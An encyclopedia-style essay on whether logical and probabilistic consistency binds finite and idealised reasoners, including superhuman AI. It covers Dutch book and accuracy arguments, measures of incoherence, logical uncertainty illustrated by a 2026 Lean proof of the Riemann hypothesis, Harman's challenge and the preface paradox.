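# Whether the rules of consistent reasoning bind agents of any intelligence

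## The claim that no intelligence is exempt from consistency

The rules of consistent reasoning are the constraints that logic and probability theory place on an agent's beliefs. An agent here is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. The most familiar rule forbids contradiction, such as believing both that a shop is open and that it is closed. Other rules cover what an agent should conclude from its beliefs, how its degrees of confidence should fit together, and how its confidence today should relate to its confidence tomorrow.

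Some philosophers, and more recently some writers on artificial intelligence, have held that the rules of consistent reasoning apply to every reasoner, however intelligent. On this view, a contradiction would be as much a mistake for a mind far more capable than a human one as for a schoolchild. However, at full strength the same rules require an agent to recognise every consequence of its beliefs, and no agent with finite time can work out all of them.

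### Where the claim comes from

The claim is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* quotes Immanuel Kant on "absolutely necessary rules of thought" and Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, who held that logical laws "prescribe universally how one should think if one is to think at all". On one reading of both philosophers, the rules of logic partly define thinking, much as the rules of chess define chess. Someone who pushes pieces around a board with no regard to the rules is not playing chess, whereas a driver who ignores the traffic rules is still driving. Thinking can still contain errors on this reading, because an episode only has to be open to assessment by the laws of logic to count as thinking, even if it fails. The laws would therefore apply to a superhuman intelligence too, as long as what it did was thinking.

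Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, gave the claim a modern form in a blog essay, *No One Can Exempt You From Rationality's Laws* (2007). The essay contrasts two ways of understanding the demand for evidence, as a social rule and as a mathematical law. People often treat it as a social rule that whoever wants others to accept a belief owes them evidence, and that withholding it is a kind of cheating. Other people can waive a social rule, and an offender can plead that everyone else breaks it too. Yudkowsky's example is a religious believer who answers criticism by saying that the critic cannot justify a belief in science either. Such a plea has no effect against a mathematical law. A judge may decide to penalise neither party to a contract if both behave badly, but if two engineers design their engines equally badly, neither engine will work.

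The essay's main comparison is with the second law of thermodynamics, which explains why a refrigerator needs power. Reliable cooling takes a calculable minimum of energy, and Yudkowsky argues that reliable belief takes a calculable amount of evidence. Both laws are statistical, so exceptions are possible but far too unlikely to rely on. A refrigerator could cool itself while generating electricity, and someone who has never visited New York could draw an accurate street map of it while sitting at home with the blinds closed.

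All of this is about evidence, and the 2007 essay does not discuss contradictions among beliefs or minds more capable than ours. Needing evidence is also a different requirement from being consistent. The person behind the closed blinds could draw a map on which every street joined up and no building stood in two places, and it would be consistent but wrong. A surveyor who had walked every street might record one of them with different lengths on two sheets, and that map would be inconsistent but almost entirely accurate. Someone who lacks evidence has to go out and look, whereas someone with inconsistent beliefs can find the fault by examining those beliefs, though they may not have time to do the calculation.

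Yudkowsky's later essays applied the idea to consistency. *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008) extends the point about evidence to every possible mind, arguing that a mind that starts with no information about its surroundings and ends with ten bits must have encountered some evidence and processed it in roughly the right direction. In *Beautiful Probability* (2008), Yudkowsky turns to probability theory as a whole. He grants that exact calculation is often impossible but argues that the laws of probability still hold. Nobody can compute the airflow around a Boeing 747 atom by atom, but the aircraft is still made of atoms. Similarly, nobody can put a Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows, into a real car, but its efficiency is still the upper limit for every engine working between the same two temperatures.

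The comparison with physics has a weak point, because no refrigerator has ever noticeably broken the second law of thermodynamics, while people contradict themselves every day. If consistency is a law, agents can break it. *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), another essay by Yudkowsky, formulates the claim better, as a conditional that holds without exception: if an agent's behaviour is incoherent in a certain way, it amounts to a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative would have done at least as well in every case and better in some. Yudkowsky adds that this is true "whether or not you have the computing power to do any better". In this form the claim is mathematical, and a theorem about all agents applies to them however intelligent they are. How much the theorems establish and whether the agent could have avoided the loss are separate questions.

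*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, extends the claim to very capable machines. It predicts that strong optimisation will remove the incoherences humans could foresee, but concedes that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any agent with limited computing power.

### What the rules require

The simplest rules apply to beliefs that an agent either holds or does not hold. A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ben believes that Ann is either at the museum or at a concert, that she is not at the museum, and that she is not at a concert. These three beliefs cannot all be true, so Ben can tell, without checking where Ann is, that at least one of them is false.

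Deductive closure is the property of believing everything that follows from what one believes. If Ben believes that Ann is at either the museum or the concert, and learns that she is not at the museum, closure requires him to believe that she is at the concert. Until he draws that conclusion, his beliefs are consistent but not closed. Closure requires far more than consistency does. Somebody with no beliefs is consistent without effort, but even a single belief has infinitely many consequences, some of them very hard to find. Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it knows every truth of logic and all the consequences of its knowledge.

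Most beliefs come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the laws of probability as "coherence constraints" on such numbers. Writing P(A) for the credence in a claim A, there are three basic laws, or axioms:

- P(A) is never below 0.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

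Credences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of probability. Someone with credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not is incoherent. The two claims exclude each other, so the credence that one or the other is true should be the sum of the two credences, 1.2. But "it will rain or it will not" is a logical truth, so its credence has to be 1.

The axioms also imply that if A entails B, then P(B) must be at least as high as P(A). B can be true either with A or without it, and these two cases exclude each other. Since A is never true without B, the first case has credence P(A). So P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term cannot be negative.

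The philosopher Bas van Fraassen also proposed a rule, now known as the reflection principle, that links an agent's present credences to its future ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* state it as P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x, where the upright bar means "on the supposition that" and pₜ(A) is the agent's credence in A at a later time t. Supposing that my later credence in A will be x, my credence in A now should be x. Present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences the agent might come to have, each weighted by its probability. If a patient expects a test result to move their credence in having an illness to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, their credence now should be 0.5. The principle is plausible only where the agent expects to change its mind by learning something. A guest who expects to be drunk by midnight and sure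 they can drive has no reason to adopt that confidence at noon.

### Finite agents and idealised ones

Whether an agent can obey these rules depends on what kind of agent it is. A finite agent runs a program with a finite budget of time and memory, however large. This category includes much more than human beings. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use "superintelligence" for something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, that still obeys the physical laws of our universe. Such a thing is a finite agent if some program describes what it does.

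An idealised agent is an imagined reasoner with no limit on computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* explains that philosophers defend this idealisation by comparing it with physicists' frictionless models. Critics doubt the comparison, and some question whether a being that has all its conclusions at once is reasoning.

The idealised agent has to be stronger than a computer with endless time. A question is computable if some program always halts with the right answer, and a real number is computable if a program can give it to any precision requested. The idealised agent can also settle questions that have definite answers but are not computable. For example, it can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can do for all programs.

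Not every computable question is practical to answer. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or the cube. One way to check beliefs for consistency is to go through every combination of true and false for the propositions involved and see whether any combination makes all the beliefs true. Ten independent propositions give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. With about 140, a case the philosopher Christopher Cherniak raised in 1986, there are 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², combinations, and by the Internet Encyclopedia's account an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them. The cube of 140, by comparison, is under three million. (The encyclopedia mistakenly calls the combinations pairs of beliefs; 140 beliefs form only 9,730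 pairs.)

Faster hardware does little for this method because each additional proposition doubles the work. A machine twice as fast can handle only one more proposition in the same time. A cleverer method might do much better, but checking the consistency of statements built from "and", "or" and "not" is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a program can verify in polynomial time. No one has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists.

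### The mathematician of 2020

A recent event in mathematics shows how demanding the full standard is. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it places all the function's "non-trivial" zeros on a single line, and so gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

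A mathematician in 2020 could have had a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis, which looks like good judgement, and still been incoherent. Every non-trivial zero that anyone had computed lay on the line, but there was no proof. Rubinstein found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the eventual proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Call those axioms A and the hypothesis R. A entailed R in 2020 just as it does now, because entailment doesn't depend on anyone knowing about it. By the rule derived above, P(R) must be at least P(A). If the mathematician's credence in the axioms was 0.99, a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis was therefore incoherent, and if it was 1, the only coherent credence in the hypothesis was 1. The mathematician could also have restored coherence by lowering their credence in the axioms to 0.9, but no unsolved problem about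 primes would have been a sensible reason to do that.

The mathematician lacked a deduction rather than an observation, and nobody alive in 2020 could have supplied that deduction. The mathematician's uncertainty was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a claim that the available axioms or beliefs already settle. The full standard does not allow it. Oddly, a colleague who had been certain of the hypothesis on a hunch would have satisfied the standard on this point, while the careful mathematician did not.

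### Three questions

To say that this mathematician was not exempt from the laws of probability could mean several things, and the general claim is easier to assess as three questions:

1. Does a violation cost an agent something at every level of capability?
2. Can any agent comply fully?
3. Do more capable agents comply more closely?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The usual argument that violations are costly is that incoherent credences commit an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. Even if this argument succeeds for every agent, it does not show whether the agent could have done better. In the mathematician's case, it is unclear who would have collected the money, since a bookmaker in 2020 did not know the proof either.

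Whether an agent can fully comply with the rules of consistent reasoning is partly a mathematical question. An idealised agent can, because it is defined as having no limits that would prevent it. For a finite agent, the task may be slow, or it may be impossible for any program. More computing power helps only if the task is slow. If no finite agent can fully comply, the rules might still be used to measure how far each one falls short, as the Carnot limit is for engines that never reach it.

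That use of the rules suggests, but does not establish, that more intelligent agents follow them more closely. The Internet Encyclopedia reports the view that better reasoners come closer to the ideal. Its example is reflective adults, who plausibly check more of their beliefs for consistency than young children do. But adults also have more beliefs to check. Ten beliefs form 45 pairs that might conflict, and a thousand form almost half a million, so an agent that learns quickly could get better at finding contradictions and still end up with more of them.

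## What an inconsistency costs

Philosophers have two main arguments that incoherent credences are a defect in anyone who holds them. The Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, is that such a person would be sure to lose money on some set of bets they consider fair. The accuracy argument, which James Joyce published in 1998, is that for any incoherent credences, some alternative set is closer to the truth in every possible world. The theorems behind both arguments apply regardless of how intelligent the agent is.

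### Bets that lose either way

The Dutch book argument treats a credence as a price, so someone with credence 0.6 in a claim should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1.00 if the claim is true. The person in the earlier example has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. A bookmaker offers this person two tickets, one that pays 1.00 if it rains and another that pays 1.00 if it stays dry. The person therefore buys both for a total of 1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the person gets back 1.00 and loses 0.20 whether or not it rains.

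A person whose credences are too low loses money by selling tickets. With credence 0.4 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation, the person would sell both tickets for a total of 0.80 and then owe 1.00. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a similar loss for violations of each axiom. Somebody with credence 0.9 in a logical truth, for example, will sell for 0.90 a ticket that is certain to pay 1.00.

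De Finetti proved that every violation of the axioms allows a book of this kind. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, states the theorem for any collection of possible worlds. Each world is represented by a list of numbers, with 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. The two worlds in the rain example give (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weighted averages of these lists are the pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A Dutch book exists against an agent exactly when its credences are not a weighted average of the lists. If the worlds are the ones that classical logic allows, the weighted averages are exactly the coherent credences.

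Credences inside the set are safe from Dutch books. If an agent's credences are a weighted average of the worlds, then any ticket it buys or sells at its own price has average winnings of zero under the same weights, and so does any finite set of such tickets. A Dutch book loses in every world, so its average would have to be below zero, and no set of these tickets can meet that condition. If the credences are outside the set, a straight boundary separates them from all the averages, and the slope of that boundary gives the stakes for a Dutch book.

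In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse Dutch book theorem, which shows that coherent credences protect an agent from sure loss. Without this theorem, the Dutch book argument would give no reason to be coherent, because coherent agents might be just as exposed. But the theorem covers only certain kinds of bets, and an agent that satisfies the three axioms can still lose to a book that exploits a violation of the reflection principle.

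The theorems also assume classical logic. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (Negri, 2018) proves a similar result for a three-valued logic, in which a claim may be neither true nor false. In that logic, the betting argument supports a different set of axioms.

### How large the loss is

The sure loss from a Dutch book grows with the size of the bets, so a measure of incoherence has to adjust for that size. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) divided the sure loss by the size of the bets, which they measured from each side's point of view and from a neutral one. The resulting rate depends on how size is measured. The loss of 0.20 on the rain tickets is a sixth of the 1.20 that the buyer paid, but a tenth of the two tickets' combined face value of 2.00.

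If the loss is measured against the total that the tickets promise, the largest guaranteed loss per unit equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest change in any single credence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) credits this result to Schervish and colleagues and to De Bona and Finger (2015), and gives a short proof. The bookmaker wants the bets with the best worst-case profit. By a standard minimax theorem, that profit is the same if the bookmaker sees a set of coherent credences before choosing the bets, provided it is the least profitable set to bet on. The bookmaker then does best by putting the whole stake on the claim where the agent's price differs most from the coherent one, and the profit per unit is the size of that gap. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the nearest coherent ones are 0.5 and 0.5, so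 the distance is 0.1, which matches the tenth above.

Small inconsistencies therefore cost little money. The mathematician of 2020 had credence 0.99 in the axioms and 0.9 in the Riemann hypothesis. The nearest coherent credences are 0.945 in both, so each credence was off by 0.045. A bookmaker could have sold this mathematician a ticket on the axioms for 0.99 and bought one on the hypothesis for 0.90, making a profit of 0.09. No later payment can reduce that profit, because the hypothesis is true whenever the axioms are. The two tickets promise 2.00 in total, so the rate of profit is also 0.045. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using such rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

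The Dutch book against an agent that violates reflection uses bets made at different times. Paul Teller and David Lewis worked out its structure, and Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculated how much the agent can lose. They measure the violation by the total variation, D, between the agent's present prediction and the average of its expected future predictions. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to any one event.

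Suppose that on Friday a forecaster has credence 0.75 in rain on Sunday. Saturday's readings will change that credence, and the average of the values the forecaster expects it might take is only 0.50, so D is 0.25. The forecaster starts with wealth of 1.00, and a bookmaker makes three trades at the forecaster's own prices:

1. On Friday the bookmaker sells the forecaster a ticket that pays 0.80 if it rains on Sunday. The price is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.
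2. Also on Friday, the bookmaker buys the forecaster's promise to pay, on Saturday, 0.80 times whatever credence in rain the forecaster then has. The price is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40.
3. On Saturday the bookmaker buys from the forecaster a ticket that pays 0.80 if it rains, at the forecaster's new price.

On Saturday the forecaster owes as much on the promise as the bookmaker pays for the new ticket. On Sunday the two rain tickets cancel. The forecaster therefore loses 0.20, the difference between Friday's 0.60 and 0.40, whatever the readings and the weather.

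The bookmaker can't just use larger tickets, because Reason and colleagues require the agent's wealth to cover the most it could owe on everything it has sold. After Friday the forecaster has 0.80 left and might owe 0.80. They prove that under this rule the largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth, which for D = 0.25 is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. Since D is never more than 1, a single update can cost the agent at most half its wealth.

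### Closer to the truth in every world

The accuracy argument needs a way to score credences. One common method assigns 1 to a true claim and 0 to a false one, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the credences. If a person has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will stay dry, the error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the error would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in either case, so the person would be closer to the truth.

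As Pettigrew explains, Joel Predd and colleagues generalized this in a theorem published in 2009. Some alternative dominates an agent's credences exactly when those credences lie outside the set of weighted averages in de Finetti's theorem. Dragonevskiy adds that moving to the nearest coherent credences, measured by straight-line distance, lowers the squared error in every world by at least the square of the distance moved. In the rain example, both credences move by 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which equals the drop in squared error from 0.52 to 0.50.

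The theorem holds for any continuous score that adds up the errors on separate claims and is "strictly proper", meaning that anyone with a given credence expects a smaller error from reporting it than from reporting any other. Squared error has this property, so someone with credence 0.7 who wants to minimise expected squared error should report 0.7. Plain distance from the truth does not have it, since the same person would expect a smaller error from reporting 1. Using plain distance would also undo the argument, because the errors of any pair of credences in the rain example would add up to 2 across the two worlds, so no pair could have a smaller error than another in both. A supporter of the accuracy argument therefore has to defend the choice of score. Strict propriety is a reasonable requirement, because without it people can expect a smaller error from abandoning the credences they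 think best supported.

An incoherent agent can be more accurate than many coherent ones. A person with credence 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in dry weather is coherent, but if the day is dry, their squared error is about 1.96, almost four times that of the incoherent person. The dominance theorem guarantees only that some other set of credences would have been more accurate than the incoherent person's, whether or not it rained.

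### Can an agent just refuse to bet?

Most people never meet a bookmaker who knows their credences, and anyone who does can refuse to bet. These would be good defences of incoherence if the trouble with it were losing money. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes situations in which an agent has to post prices and an opponent who is trying to win chooses the bets. Coherent prices are prudent in such situations, but few decisions resemble them.

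Reversing every trade in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". The person with 0.6 and 0.6 would make 0.20 whatever happened by selling the two rain tickets for 0.60 each. Hájek points out that coherent people can make sure gains too, if we consider bets they find favourable as well as those they find exactly fair. A coherent person with 0.5 and 0.5 would gladly buy both tickets at 0.40 each and make the same 0.20. The difference is that only an incoherent person will accept a sure loss.

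Many defenders of the argument follow Ramsey in treating the lost money as a symptom. Ramsey wrote that an incoherent person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The pair of rain tickets is worth exactly 1.00 to anyone who considers it as a pair, but the incoherent person values it at 1.20 when the tickets come one at a time. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency. It would be a fault in a person who lived alone on an island, so it doesn't matter whether any bookmaker exists. (Money pumps are the parallel argument about inconsistent preferences.)

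This reply works well for the rain tickets but less well for uncertainty about theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they have not heard of the proof. That person is incoherent if the axioms demand certainty in every necessary truth. But they need not have put two values on the same thing, and their mind does not seem divided.

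Incoherence can affect decisions that don't involve betting. Reason and colleagues studied statistical models that choose which data to collect next. Several standard formulas for the value of new data agree if the model is coherent, but they led to different choices of data under every approximate model the team tested. A user who chose a formula for convenience would have changed the experiment without meaning to. The harm depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were, so the incoherence was a warning sign but a poor guide to the size of the harm.

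### Do bets have to add up?

A harder objection is that finding each bet in a set fair does not commit someone to finding the whole set fair. Someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 dollars for the bus might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but refuse to take both, since losing both would mean walking home. The book against 0.6 and 0.6 works only if the person accepts both bets.

One reply is to measure the bets in utility, a scale of how much the agent values each outcome, which would already include the walk home. David Christensen instead considers "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argues that if incoherent credences are defective in simple agents, they are defective in everyone. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the sure loss arises from the simple agent's credences and preferences together. It does not follow that the same credences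 are defective in someone with different preferences.

Brian Hedden found that the argument also assumes part of its conclusion. The usual way to value a bet takes the agent's credence that a claim is false to be 1 minus its credence that the claim is true, but the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 breaks that rule. Suppose this person used both of their actual credences to value buying the rain ticket for 0.60. With credence 0.6 in gaining 0.40 and credence 0.6 in losing 0.60, they would value the purchase at 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12. They would refuse the ticket at that price and pay at most 0.50 for it. The same limit applies to the other ticket, and at 0.50 each there is no Dutch book. An agent with incoherent credences can thus still bet coherently if it evaluates bets in this unusual way.

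The accuracy argument avoids most of these difficulties, so it is the better of the two for inconsistencies like the one about rain. It doesn't need a bookmaker, it applies even to agents who refuse to bet, and it doesn't depend on how much they value money. It does add up errors across separate claims, but this is easier to justify than adding up dollars, because one error doesn't make another worse in the way that losing one bet can make losing a second worse.

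### What the bookmaker has to know

Anyone can construct the book against probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather, because the bookmaker needs only to notice that the two exclude each other. The buyer could notice this just as easily. But to a bookmaker without the proof, the two trades against the mathematician of 2020 would have looked like an ordinary gamble on an open problem.

In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), Eells describes a bookmaker who needs no more factual knowledge than the agent, only enough logic and mathematics to detect the incoherence. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out that a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that a reasoner lacks can make a book against that reasoner, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every book. They call this standard implausibly strong.

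People do not usually think it irrational to lose money to someone who knows more. If a bookmaker has already seen the result of a race, everyone who bets against that bookmaker will lose, even those with sensible credences. In another debate about Dutch books, *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) counts the bets as legitimate because the bookmaker exploits no information that the agent lacks. In 1967, Ian Hacking had proposed a similar restriction for logic, under which the bookmaker may know no more logic than the agent does. The book against the mathematician is not legitimate under this restriction, on which Hacking based a weaker theory of probability.

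A defender of full coherence can answer that logical ignorance is a special case. A gambler who has not seen the race has to get the result from outside, whereas a bookmaker can work out a Dutch book from the agent's credences alone, and so could the agent. The difference is real, but its importance depends on how much thinking the agent would have to do. Noticing that two credences add up to 1.2 takes a moment. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would take vastly more thought, and telling a mathematician that the answer is already implicit in the axioms would be no practical help.

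Eells thinks Hacking's restriction goes too far. If the bookmaker can know only what the agent knows, an agent unaware of its incoherence is safe from every permitted book, however obvious the mistake. An agent could then qualify as rational by never checking for incoherence. Eells would prefer to draw the line according to how complex a logical fact is, or to allow degrees of rationality, but he does not work out a measure of complexity.

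### Accuracy and the worlds that count

Pettigrew shows that the accuracy argument has this problem too, even though it involves no bookmaker, because both theorems depend on which worlds they include. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in a conjecture C and 0.6 in another mathematical claim, D. D is true exactly when C is false, but the proof is long and nobody has found it. Across the worlds that logic allows, 0.5 and 0.5 dominate 0.6 and 0.6, as in the rain example. But this person has not ruled out a world in which C and D are both true, where the squared error would be 0.32 for their credences and 0.50 for the alternative. If the theorems also include the worlds where C and D are both true or both false, the weighted averages cover every pair of credences from 0 to 1, so no alternative dominates the person's credences and no Dutch book exists against them.

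Pettigrew concludes that the accuracy of credences should be compared across the worlds the agent has not yet ruled out, whether by observation or by reasoning. If only the actual world counted, it would be irrational to be uncertain about anything, including tomorrow's weather, since certainty in the truth is always more accurate. Counting every world that is possible in the broadest sense is also too strict. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so there is no possible world in which Carmichael had a particular mentor and Ture did not. Someone who doesn't know about the name change can reasonably have different credences in the claims that Carmichael had that mentor and that Ture did, even though some other pair of credences is more accurate in every possible world.

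On its own, this answer would excuse laziness, which was Eells's complaint about Hacking's answer. Pettigrew adds a duty to think, based on a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good: an agent should look for information whenever the expected improvement in its later decisions is greater than what the agent loses by looking. Suppose an engineer has credence 0.9 that a program is free of a certain bug. Releasing the program gains 1 if the bug is absent and loses 5 if it is present, so releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the engineer first works out whether the bug is there, and releases the program only if it is not, the expected value is 0.9. The reasoning adds 0.5 to the expected value, so it is worth doing if the engineer loses less than that by doing it.

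The demand for coherence is stricter for more intelligent agents. A faster reasoner can settle the same question with less effort, so it has less excuse for leaving the question open. An agent with no limits could reason without any effort, and Pettigrew accepts that such an agent should be logically omniscient, although it would still need resources to make observations. A superhuman agent that gave credence 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to dry weather would have less excuse than a person who made the same mistake.

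Whether an agent is likely to lose money on theorems it cannot yet prove depends on who else can prove them. A mind far ahead of all its rivals might have many incoherent credences about unproved theorems and never meet anyone able to exploit them. A person who traded with that mind would risk losing money on every theorem that it had proved and they had not. In November 2026, anyone who had the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before its release could have bought tickets on the hypothesis at 0.90 without risk, from sellers whose credences were as careful as the evidence allowed.

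## Whether a better reasoner could follow different rules

The betting and accuracy arguments assume that logic places demands on belief, and in their usual form they assume that the logic is classical. Philosophers have challenged both assumptions. If either challenge succeeded, a good enough reasoner might be right to follow different rules from those described so far.

### What follows and what to believe

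Suppose Ben believes that Ann has the evening off, and that if she does, she is at the concert. It follows that she is at the concert. Logicians call this pattern, from p and "if p then q" to q, modus ponens. Ben then walks into the museum and sees Ann there. He would be foolish to conclude that she is at the concert. He should give up one of his two beliefs, but logic does not determine which.

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman built a general challenge on cases like this, and it is best known from his book *Change in View* (1986). His earlier paper *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) had already argued that logic is about what follows from what, whereas reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs, which can mean dropping some as well as adding others. Modus ponens has no exceptions, but any matching advice about belief has many. A conclusion may be absurd, or it may be too trivial to be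 worth believing. If Ann has the evening off, it follows that she has the evening off or it is Tuesday, that she has the evening off or it is Wednesday, and so on endlessly. An agent with limited memory would be irrational to fill it with such trivial conclusions.

Harman finds exceptions even to the advice to avoid inconsistency. Someone who discovers a contradiction among their beliefs may lack the time or ability to work out how best to fix it. Harman thinks that person can live with the contradiction and try to keep it isolated, as most people should do with a clever paradox. He also doubts that logic is special here, since people also should not go on believing things they know cannot all be true for chemical or geological reasons.

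The challenge limits what the laws of logic can require, but only part of it depends on the agent being limited. An agent with endless memory needn't worry about clutter, but it should still drop a belief when it sees Ann in the museum.

### Rules that link logic to belief

In a 2004 talk summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John MacFarlane set out the possible replies to Harman as bridge principles, general rules that lead from a fact about what follows from what to a norm about belief. He varied three features. A rule can state what the agent ought to do, may do or has a reason to do. It can concern believing the conclusion or merely not disbelieving it. The norm can apply to the conclusion alone, to the premises and conclusion separately, or to the whole combination. These options combine to give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 principles.

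The simplest rule is that anyone who believes the premises ought to believe the conclusion. Ben's case refutes it. The philosopher John Broome gives another objection. Every claim entails itself, so the rule would require people to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they came to believe it. Both problems disappear if the "ought" covers the whole combination, so that the agent must not believe the premises without believing the conclusion. Ben can then comply by dropping a premise, but he must still believe every trivial consequence of the premises he keeps. A weaker rule only forbids believing the premises while disbelieving the conclusion, and Ben can satisfy it by having no opinion about Ann and Tuesdays.

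A limited reasoner can break even the weaker rule and have no way of finding out. The encyclopedia gives the example of a claim about whole numbers that follows from the standard axioms, but whose shortest proof has more steps than the visible universe has protons. The usual repair is to restrict the rule to consequences that the agent recognises. People who never look for consequences would then find the rule easy to obey, and Eells made the same complaint about Hacking's bookmaker. A duty to look needs some other basis, such as Pettigrew's comparison of the benefits and drawbacks of thinking.

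The most promising rule for a limited reasoner is that it ought not to disbelieve what it can see follows from its other beliefs. Stronger principles may still have a use. In *Three ways in which logic might be normative* (2018), Florian Steinberger argues that the debate conflates directions for the reasoner, standards for evaluating beliefs from outside, and grounds for praise or blame. No limited reasoner could follow full deductive closure as a direction, and it would be unfair to blame one for failing to. Closure could still serve as a standard for evaluating beliefs, just as a perfect score can be the standard for an exam even if nobody will ever achieve it.

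### A book with a mistake in it

Even the modest rule runs into the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. An author has researched every claim in a long book and believes each one. The author also knows that even carefully researched long books nearly always contain a mistake, and so admits in the preface that this one does too. The claims in the book and the admission in the preface cannot all be true.

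Suppose the book contains 1,000 independent claims and the author has credence 0.999 in each. The chance that they are all true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the author's credence that the book contains a mistake should be about 0.63. These credences are coherent, but if the author believes each claim and also believes that there is a mistake, the beliefs are inconsistent. A credence of 0.63 may be too low for belief, in which case the author could suspend judgment about the preface's claim that there is a mistake. A longer book rules this out, because with 5,000 such claims the credence that there is a mistake is above 0.99.

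Hartry Field has proposed a bridge principle for credences that allows for this. If a conclusion follows from n premises, the credence in it should be at least the sum of the credences in the premises, minus (n − 1). Equivalently, the doubt about the conclusion should be no greater than the sum of the doubts about the premises. For 100 of the author's claims, the doubts add up to 0.1, so the credence that all 100 are true must be at least 0.9. For 1,000 claims, the doubts add up to 1, so the minimum is 0. The author's 0.37 is above the minimum because the claims are independent. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket also has a 0.999 chance of losing, but the chance that they all lose is 0, which equals the minimum.

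Becoming consistent could make the author less accurate, by the author's own estimate. The author expects one of the 1,000 claims to be false, and the belief that the book contains a mistake has a 0.37 chance of being false, so the expected number of false beliefs is about 1.37. If the author instead believed that the book had no mistakes, the beliefs would be consistent, but the expected number of false beliefs would rise to about 1.63.

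Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran have proposed a weaker rule than consistency, modelled on the accuracy argument for credences. A set of beliefs passes unless some alternative set is never less accurate and sometimes more accurate. Any such alternative to the author's beliefs would have a lower expected number of mistakes. But the author already believes the more probable side of all 1,001 questions, so no other set of answers has a lower expected number, and the author's beliefs pass.

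None of this depends on limited computing power. Even an idealised agent may have to learn about the world from instruments and witnesses that are sometimes wrong. If it believes whatever is probable enough, it will end up in the author's position.

One reply is that such an agent needs no full beliefs. Richard Jeffrey thought philosophers should drop the notion of full belief and talk only of credences, and the author's credences are coherent. This reply suits an idealised agent better than a finite one. Harman argues that finite creatures can rarely reason with probabilities, because the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. Unless the claims are assumed to be independent, credences for every combination of 1,000 claims can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 separate numbers, more than 10³⁰⁰. A related reply is that an agent should fully believe only what it is certain of. Its beliefs would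 then be consistent, but it would have very few about anything outside logic.

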